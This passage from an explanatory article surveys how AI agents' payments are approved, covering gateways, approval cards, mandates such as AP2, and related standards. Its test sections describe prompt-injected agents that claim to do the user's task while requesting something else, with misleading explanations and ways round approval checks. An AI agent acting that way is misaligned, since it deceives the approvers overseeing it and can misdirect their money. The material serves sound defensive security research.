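4. The gateway saves the description and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The officer opens the gateway's approval page on the phone and reads a card that the gateway has generated from the saved description.
6. The officer approves with a passkey, which signs a challenge that contains the digest.
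7. The agent comes back with the reference number, and the gateway makes the saved payment. If the agent sends different details this time, the gateway refuses and pays nothing.

The gateway also refuses requests that it can't describe completely. It has a fixed list of the details each tool accepts, and it rejects a payment with an unknown field or two amounts. If a tool has no list, the gateway always asks the user. These checks take a few milliseconds, so nearly all of the delay comes from the officer reading and deciding.

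The passkey has to stay on the phone, because the agent might be able to use a synced copy on the laptop.

### What goes on the card

With invented values, a simplified card might look like this:

```
PAY 4,800.00 EUR to "SUPPLIER-4417"

Note: first payment to this account

Details
  amount       4800.00 EUR
  to_account   "SUPPLIER-4417"
  reference    "INV-2093"

Requested by invoice-agent for finance-officer
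Expires at 10:03

Agent's explanation (untrusted)        [show]
```

The gateway follows strict rules so that two different actions never produce the same card. It names every recipient in the title, makes hidden characters visible, and adds a warning when it shortens a long value. It shows field names from the agent in a separate section, where the officer can't mistake them for the gateway's own labels.

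The card marks the agent's explanation as untrusted because the gateway cannot check it. If a forged invoice has misled the agent, the explanation will probably repeat the false story. If an attacker controls the agent, the explanation can contain whatever is most likely to persuade the officer. The passkey's signature also doesn't cover the explanation. ASU therefore hides the explanation until the officer chooses to open it. If the agent claims that a user asked for the action, ASU also marks that claim as unverified.

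### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that the gateway carries out an action only if the person approved that action, however many sessions an attacker opens. The proof depends on three assumptions:

- The person decides from the gateway's part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
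- Nobody else can register the person's first passkey.
- The approval page shows the card that belongs to the challenge the phone signs.

Tamarin found an attack when any one of these assumptions was removed. ASU supports the assumption about registration by requiring a one-time code that reaches the user outside the agent's channels. The assumption about the page is necessary because a passkey signs its challenge without displaying it. The agent can't alter that page, but someone who took over the gateway could.

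The assumption about the person is the hardest to guarantee. If a false explanation leads the officer to approve a payment they misunderstand, the signature still gives the company a sound record of which payment the phone signed. How often this happens depends on how people read cards, which a proof can't establish.

### An audit of existing software

Most developers don't write an approval step from scratch. They use an agent runtime, which is software that runs the agent and can pause it until somebody approves an action. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes in 2026, testing nine and reading the code of the tenth. Their results have twelve rows because two of the runtimes offer two approval mechanisms each. They could not measure every property in every row:

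| Property | Rows measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | 8 | 3 passed, 1 passed partly, 4 failed |
| Single use | 7 | 2 passed, 5 passed partly |
| Limits on requests | 7 | All failed |

The OpenAI Agents SDK, the MCP Python SDK and one of AutoGen's two mechanisms passed the binding test. Google's ADK partly passed. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and one of CrewAI's mechanisms failed, meaning something other than the approver could change the action after approval. The CrewAI gap was of low severity.

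In the five runtimes with partial results for single use, an approval could take effect twice if the program returned to an earlier saved state after a crash. The officer's company could then pay €4,800 twice.

Kodathala and colleagues concluded that none of the runtimes they examined produced a record that a third party could verify. They read the runtimes' interfaces rather than running experiments, and they considered only what each runtime provides by default. A careful developer can close several of the gaps, and later versions may behave differently.

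They also tested several approval designs and found that most failures concerned the display. MCP's form prompts produced identical requests for payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts. MCP's rules already direct sensitive approvals to a web page outside the client, the feature WorkOS recommends for re-authentication. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit did best among the outside designs because it tied each approval to the whole action. But it accepted 50 pending requests at once because its designers leave limits to the company using it.

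### Tests with false descriptions

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU using programs that imitate different kinds of approver, rather than people. They ran 27,108 scripted trials across ASU and eight other settings, including one with no approval. When an approval was not tied to a specific action, every attempt to change or reuse it afterwards succeeded. ASU stopped all of these attempts, as expected from its design.

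To test the card, they used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which hidden instructions try to redirect an agent. They replayed 609 combinations of a task and an attack. In each, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting something else. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

| What the approver sees | Approver compares the request with the task | Approver trusts the agent's words |
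|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| ASU's card with the explanation | 3% | 54% |
| ASU's card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The remaining 3% all came from actions that the policy allowed without approval. The approver in the middle column is better than any real person, because it compares the whole card with a perfect description of the task. The approver in the last column always believes the agent if it can see the explanation. Real people probably fall between the two, so the company should leave the explanation out of payment cards. The officer can find the invoice by its reference number instead.

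Approvers also make mistakes when the card shows too little. In a related test, the agent described its actions honestly and a simulated approver overlooked some details at assumed rates. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the card showed only the payee and amount, and 6% of the time with the full card. Much of the difference came from emails, because the shorter card left out the subject, the text and extra recipients. For a bank transfer, the amount and account number cover most of what matters, so shortening the card would probably lead to fewer additional successful attacks.

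### A second device and repeated requests

ASU's second device made no measurable difference. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a setup that showed the same card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The results matched in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and throughout AgentDojo. The other three comparisons differed only because ASU also offered standing permissions.

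*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar card that runs inside a web browser and needs no second device. The card shows the pending action, read from the page's underlying form, in the browser's own frame, which a web page can't alter. The browser checks the action again just before carrying it out. In 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded at least 68% of the time without the card and never with it, while the agent completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. A scripted approver made the decisions here too.

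The officer should still approve on the phone, because the main reason to use a separate device is that an attacker may control the computer's screen, and neither experiment tested that. A company whose agent runs on a remote server, with no access to anyone's laptop, would gain less from phone approval, but it would still get a signature that an auditor can check.

Limits on requests helped, but often failed to stop the agent from getting a harmful request approved. In one test, the agent could send up to 30 harmful requests in a session, and without limits it always got at least one approved. By default, ASU allows one open request per session and three per user, accepts six calls a minute from each session, and locks the agent out after three refusals. With limits on, the agent succeeded in 45% to 60% of the tests.

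A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If an approver wrongly accepts 20% of harmful requests, independently each time, the chance of accepting at least one of three is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and the chance of accepting at least one of 30 is 99.9%. If the company locked the agent out after a single refusal, the chance would fall to 20%, but someone would have to restart the agent after every honest mistake. A lockout seems reasonable for an agent that asks for one new payment a day.

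Kodathala and colleagues also simulated approvers who become less careful with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the policy required approval for everything, and in 31% when it required approval only for amounts and new payees. Under the second policy, most successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so a company can't use these results to choose between them.

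### How people respond to approval screens

The closest test with real people examined requests that look harmless on their own. Suppose the officer asks the agent to send only summary totals to the auditor. The agent builds a file from the full invoices and asks for approval to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a short prompt gives the officer no reason to refuse.

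Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to decide on such requests, as well as on ones whose fault was visible in the request itself. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests:

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
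| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instruction and a log of earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen placed the user's original instruction above a statement of what the action would do, with links to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain because the adjusted estimate ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more.

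Only 20 people used each screen, and harmful requests were far more common than they would be at work. Even so, people using the best screen approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

Other studies confirm that accurate information isn't enough. Anthropic's testers saw the true text of the planted command, and most still approved it. In Yan's experiment, the prompts accurately described the data, recipient or amount involved. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. They seem to have considered whether an action looked harmful more than whether they had asked for it. People might therefore also approve an unrequested payment to a new supplier, because it looks about as ordinary as a call to an airport.

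Warnings help more when people can easily check them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with an assistant that the researchers had manipulated. People noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases when they saw a notice at the start, and in 25.0% when alerts interrupted their work. The alerts raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% on a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% on an email task, where checking took more effort.

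Some participants trusted the assistant more because it displayed warnings. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so its exact percentages are uncertain. It also tested whether people noticed a problem, not whether they approved an action. The results still support showing the account number in large type next to a note that the payee is new, since the officer can check those details more easily than a general warning about risk.

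### Language models as approvers

Some companies now let a language model approve an agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and looked at commercial agents. It found that commercial agents tend to offer approval by a model as the only alternative to constantly prompting the user, and that users can't always control it.

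Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. Each model saw the user's request with either the agent's description of the action or ASU's card. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the description and 98% when they saw the card. Every model did better with the card. In one case, the agent's description of an email left out a recipient, and all 15 models approved the email when they saw the description but refused it when they saw the card.

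The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. Many messages contained placeholder text instead of real content, and the models objected to the agent sending it. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. Someone whose agent makes 60 harmless requests a day would see about ten wrong refusals a day at 16% and about one at 2%. The placeholders don't explain why the models detected more attacks with the card. The models would still have detected 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

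A model's approval can't replace the officer's, because it doesn't show that the officer was present or agreed to anything. The model also has only the information the company gives it. It can compare a payment with an invoice, but it can't detect that the company never ordered the goods unless someone supplies that information. Microsoft's toolkit therefore doesn't count a model's advice where human approval is required.

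In the tests, each model usually gave the same answer when it saw the same card again, so an attacker who found a misleading request that worked could probably reuse it. People are less consistent because they get tired and skip lines, so the results are limited evidence of how they would respond.

The officer's company could still use a model to stop suspicious payments before they reach the officer, but it should not let the model release them. Anthropic, whose coding agent relies on such a check by default, also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

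### Effects that the request does not reveal

An approval card can describe a request accurately and still leave out what it will cause. This is common with coding agents, because a short command can run a long program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a setup command that looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything hidden in the setup script.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command before anyone approves it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there without network access, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A language model then compares these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the saved copy.

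In tests where the harm was inside a program that the command started, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the program was harmless. Wu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that its own model, which reads the conversation and the commands but not their results, missed 17% of real actions that went too far. That figure comes from different cases, so it isn't directly comparable with Caper's results.

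The bank can't try out a payment this way because it can't restore a saved copy once the money has left. But the gateway can look up related facts before requesting approval. If the company has already paid invoice INV-2093, the card could show this above the approval button. The gateway should take that information directly from records in the accounting system that the agent can't edit.

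## Approving an AI agent's actions in advance

So far, the officer has approved each payment after the agent prepared it. The officer has to be reachable, and the agent has to wait for an answer. The alternative is a mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may do, within what limits and until when. The officer signs it once, and the agent can then make any payment the mandate allows, even when the officer is unavailable.

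With a mandate, the officer decides before knowing all the facts. At 9 a.m., the officer can allow the agent to pay three familiar suppliers but can't check an invoice that won't arrive until noon.

### What a mandate has to specify

A mandate for one working day might look like this, with invented values:

```
agent_key       8c41...   (invoice-agent)
services        pay.bank.example
actions         prepare payments; pay listed accounts
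accounts        SUPPLIER-1102, SUPPLIER-2385, SUPPLIER-3070
max_payment     2,000 EUR
max_total       6,000 EUR
ask_again_for   unlisted accounts; payments over a limit
may_delegate    no
expires         2026-12-04 18:00
revocable_by    finance-officer, company-admin, bank
```

The agent's public key keeps the mandate from being a bearer token. The bank accepts a payment only if the agent signs it with the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the mandate can't use it.

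The mandate needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. A mandate that allowed one payment of up to €5,000 every day for 30 days would authorize up to €150,000.

Under the mandate above, the agent can pay €960 to account 1102 without a prompt. It could make six such payments, but a seventh would bring the total to €6,720, so the bank would ask the officer. The bank would also ask about the €4,800 payment to account 4417, which is over the limit and goes to an unlisted account.

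An administrator must be able to revoke the mandate if the officer is ill or has left the company. The bank has to check the mandate's status before every payment, because the signature remains mathematically valid after the mandate is revoked.

### AP2 with the officer present

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases by AI agents. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the initial version supports cards and similar methods, and real-time bank transfers are planned for later. We can apply AP2 to the officer's case by treating the supplier as the merchant and the invoice as the checkout.

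AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the customer is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either kind can be "closed", covering one exact purchase, or "open", setting limits for future purchases.

If the officer is present, the €4,800 payment goes like this:

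1. The supplier signs the invoice and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent drafts two closed mandates, each containing a digest of the signed invoice.
3. A "trusted surface" displays them, authenticates the officer and signs them. This is a screen run by ordinary code, without a language model.
4. The bank checks the payment mandate, and the supplier compares the checkout mandate with its own invoice.
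5. The supplier and the payment processor return signed receipts.

This is dynamic linking with an additional signature from the supplier. The signature shows that the invoice has not changed since the supplier issued it, but a fraudster can also sign a forged invoice.

### AP2 with the officer away

If the officer will be away, the agent drafts open mandates in advance. The officer uses the trusted surface to review and approve the limits, and the signed open mandates include the agent's public key. When the invoice arrives, the agent signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The bank then verifies both signatures and checks the payment against every limit.

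Under AP2, if a mandate contains a limit that the bank's software doesn't recognise, the bank must treat that limit as failed. It can then return the error `unresolved_constraint` and bring the officer back to approve the exact payment.

The table shows who signs what:

| What the signature covers | Officer present | Officer away |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice and its price | Supplier | Supplier |
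| The limits, expiry time and agent's public key | Not needed | Officer |
| €4,800 to this supplier for this invoice | Officer | Agent |
| The result of the payment | Payment processor | Payment processor |

When the officer is away, their signature doesn't cover the €4,800, so an open mandate with a range of amounts probably doesn't meet the European rule on dynamic linking by itself. The bank would need an exemption, such as the one for trusted payees.

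In a worked example in AP2's documentation, a customer allows an agent to spend up to $200 on a pair of shoes within one hour. The agent signs a $199 payment 13 seconds later. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task.

### Weak points for a builder to check

AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, because its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from misleading a language model. They rely on the limits to contain the damage, but the agent drafts those limits and, if misled, could propose far too generous ones. The officer's company should write its own templates and let the agent fill in only a few fields.

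The officer's signature may not come from the officer's own key, because AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign mandates after obtaining the user's consent on the company's own trusted surface. The bank then relies on that company's word that the officer agreed. The trusted surface may be part of the agent's application, so it doesn't necessarily qualify as a trusted display. For large payments, the bank should require a key that the officer controls, on a separate device.

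AP2's *Payment Mandate* also defines the maximum payment in cents but gives 100.50 as an example, so programs could interpret the unit differently. If one program writes €2,000 as 200000 cents and another reads that number as euros, the limit becomes €200,000. The same page identifies a payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website, so a bank would have to use the account number as the ID.

An agent could also try to use one open mandate for two purchases at once. AP2 requires the agent's software to wait for a signed rejection of the first purchase before attempting another. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The bank should therefore keep its own total of what the agent has spent.

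### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work alongside AP2. The FIDO Alliance describes Verifiable Intent as a single tamper-resistant record of a customer's verified identity, their instructions to an agent, and the resulting transaction.

According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, the record consists of layers. The card issuer signs the identity layer, which links the customer to a payment card or account and lasts about a year. The customer signs the intent layer, which lasts about 15 minutes if the customer is confirming a purchase. If the agent will act alone, the intent layer lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent adds an action layer with its own signature.

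The framework distinguishes the two cases by whether the intent layer contains the agent's public key. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, the key is absent when the customer confirms the final details, so the agent can only forward the approval. When the key is present, the agent can choose products and complete a purchase within the customer's limits.

If the company paid the €4,800 by card, the officer's signature would cover the exact purchase in the first case and only the limits in the second. Near the end of a 30-day mandate, the officer's recorded authentication would be almost a month old.

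The Paypers reports that merchants get enough information to judge whether they need further confirmation from an absent customer. But a supplier waiting to be paid has little reason to ask for confirmation, and a fraudulent one has none, so the decision should rest with the bank and the company's own policy.

Mastercard said it would build the framework into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, but its plan doesn't show how well the limits work in practice.

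### The Agent Authenticator proposal

An agent working alone can't use an ordinary passkey, because each use requires a gesture from a person. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes an equivalent for agents. A separate program holds the agent's private keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The language model can request an action but never receives a key.

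The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, much as a browser does for a passkey. A misled model connected to a look-alike site therefore can't obtain a signature for the bank by naming the bank.

The person signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's digest as the challenge. For each later action, the Agent Authenticator signs a set of data that includes the action, the service's challenge and the mandate's digest. Two new flags replace user presence and user verification:

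| Flag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `mb` | The agent is acting within its mandate |
| `ha` | A human approved this specific action |

For a €960 payment to a listed supplier, the Agent Authenticator would set only `mb`. The bank would learn that the payment fits the mandate, but not where the officer is or whether the officer knows about the payment.

The €4,800 payment needs fresh approval, so the Agent Authenticator would send a summary to the officer's phone. The officer's passkey would sign a digest of that payment's data, and the bank would receive the signature with the `ha` flag. The bank should check the signature instead of relying on the `ha` flag. It can also read the passkey's flags to confirm that someone was present and that the phone verified them.

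If the mandate allows delegation, the agent can pass a task to a second agent, but only with equal or narrower limits. For instance, the officer's agent could let another agent pay account 1102 but could not add account 4417 or extend the expiry time. An administrator can revoke the agent's credential, and a warning from the company's login service can also trigger revocation.

Nobody has built the full design, so there are no measurements of its speed, cost or usability. The security analysis is informal, and Ganesan plans to check it with a program such as Tamarin. An attacker with administrator rights on the computer could defeat the check that identifies which program is requesting a signature. In an assessment on paper, Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five documented incidents involving stolen or misused credentials and contained the other two.

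### Standards and drafts

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that two of its working groups were developing standards for AI agents. The new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group deals with how people delegate actions and how services recognise an authorised agent. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch. The existing Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for agents' purchases, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

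Neither group appears to have published a finished specification since then. The Alliance has published explanatory articles, including one in which Kaushik, its chief technology officer, presents the two contributions as a response to the need for a common foundation. In September, *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (McConvey, 2026) described the Alliance and the card industry as still working on identity and payment frameworks. Ganesan's review of related work in November said of FIDO only that it had formed the groups.

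According to GFTN's *Agentic Commerce*, a description of a November conference session, at least half a dozen protocols were competing, and the platforms that process agents' transactions had not settled on any of them. A builder therefore can't yet assume that a mandate from one system will work in another.

Several proposals are also circulating at the IETF as Internet-Drafts. These are working documents that expire after six months at most, and many never become standards.

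*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the draft most relevant to approving single actions, defines a receipt showing that a registered approver's key signed one exact action before it took place. The agent that proposed the action can't approve it, and a company can require several approvers. An auditor can check the receipt without contacting the company that issued it, but an offline check doesn't show whether the approver's key has since been revoked. The draft expires on 10 February 2027.

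Schrock's format lets the agent give the approver a reason of up to 280 characters, which the signature covers. The reason is useful for a later investigation, but the signature doesn't make it true. As with ASU's approval card, the officer's company should leave the agent's explanation out of payment requests.

Other drafts deal with broader permissions or with the agent's identity:

- Williams proposes an "Intent Token", which links an agent's action to limits that a person signed beforehand.
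- AIMS, a draft on agent identity, combines existing standards for identifying software and granting it access. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, listed it in April as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. By November, Ganesan was citing it as a working group's draft.
- A draft on "condition-bounded credentials" would make an agent's key usable only while a verified user is present at the device. This gives stronger evidence of presence, but the agent has to stop when the person leaves.

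### Past consent and present judgment

The main objection to mandates is that they prove only past consent. In the FIDO Alliance's announcement, Nate Soffio of the identity company Prove argued that trust in agents "can't be built on one-time checks at delegation". After the officer signs at 9 a.m., a supplier may cancel an order or a colleague may pay the same invoice. The agent's next payment could then meet every limit even though the officer would now refuse it.

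The objection to constant approval is that it is unworkable. Otsuka and colleagues argue that approval requests sent to a person's phone through the CIBA protocol can't keep up with autonomous agents. Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wants security that works "without constant user intervention". Research on habituation supports this view.

But this is a good argument only against asking about everything. Asking about the officer's one daily payment to a new account is practical.

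Inattention is still a problem with mandates, because someone has to read the limits. The ASU study tested an "allow similar" option, which lets an approver permit later actions of the same kind. The option reduced the success rate of one class of attack from 20% to 0% with a simulated approver who missed some changes, but raised it from 30% to 70% with a careless approver.

This is probably because software enforces the limits of a permission exactly, whether or not they are sensible. If the approver sets the limits carefully, they guard against the approver's later lapses, but careless limits let harmful actions through without another prompt. The approvers were simulated, so the figures don't predict how often real people would set careful or careless limits. Yan found that people with standing rules blocked fewer excessive actions, which is another reason for caution.

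The officer's company should use mandates for decisions that the officer can make well in advance. The officer already knows the three suppliers' account numbers and roughly what they charge, so the agent can pay them within tight limits. Just before each payment, the accounting system can check that the invoice is still open. The first payment to account 4417 depends on an invoice and a phone call that come later, so the officer needs to approve it at the time of payment.

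How long the mandate should last is less clear. Signing a new one every morning requires about 20 more signatures a month than a 30-day mandate, but it limits how long an outdated decision stays in force. Signing the same text every day can become a habit too, so the approval page should show what has changed since the previous mandate, such as a new account number or a higher limit.
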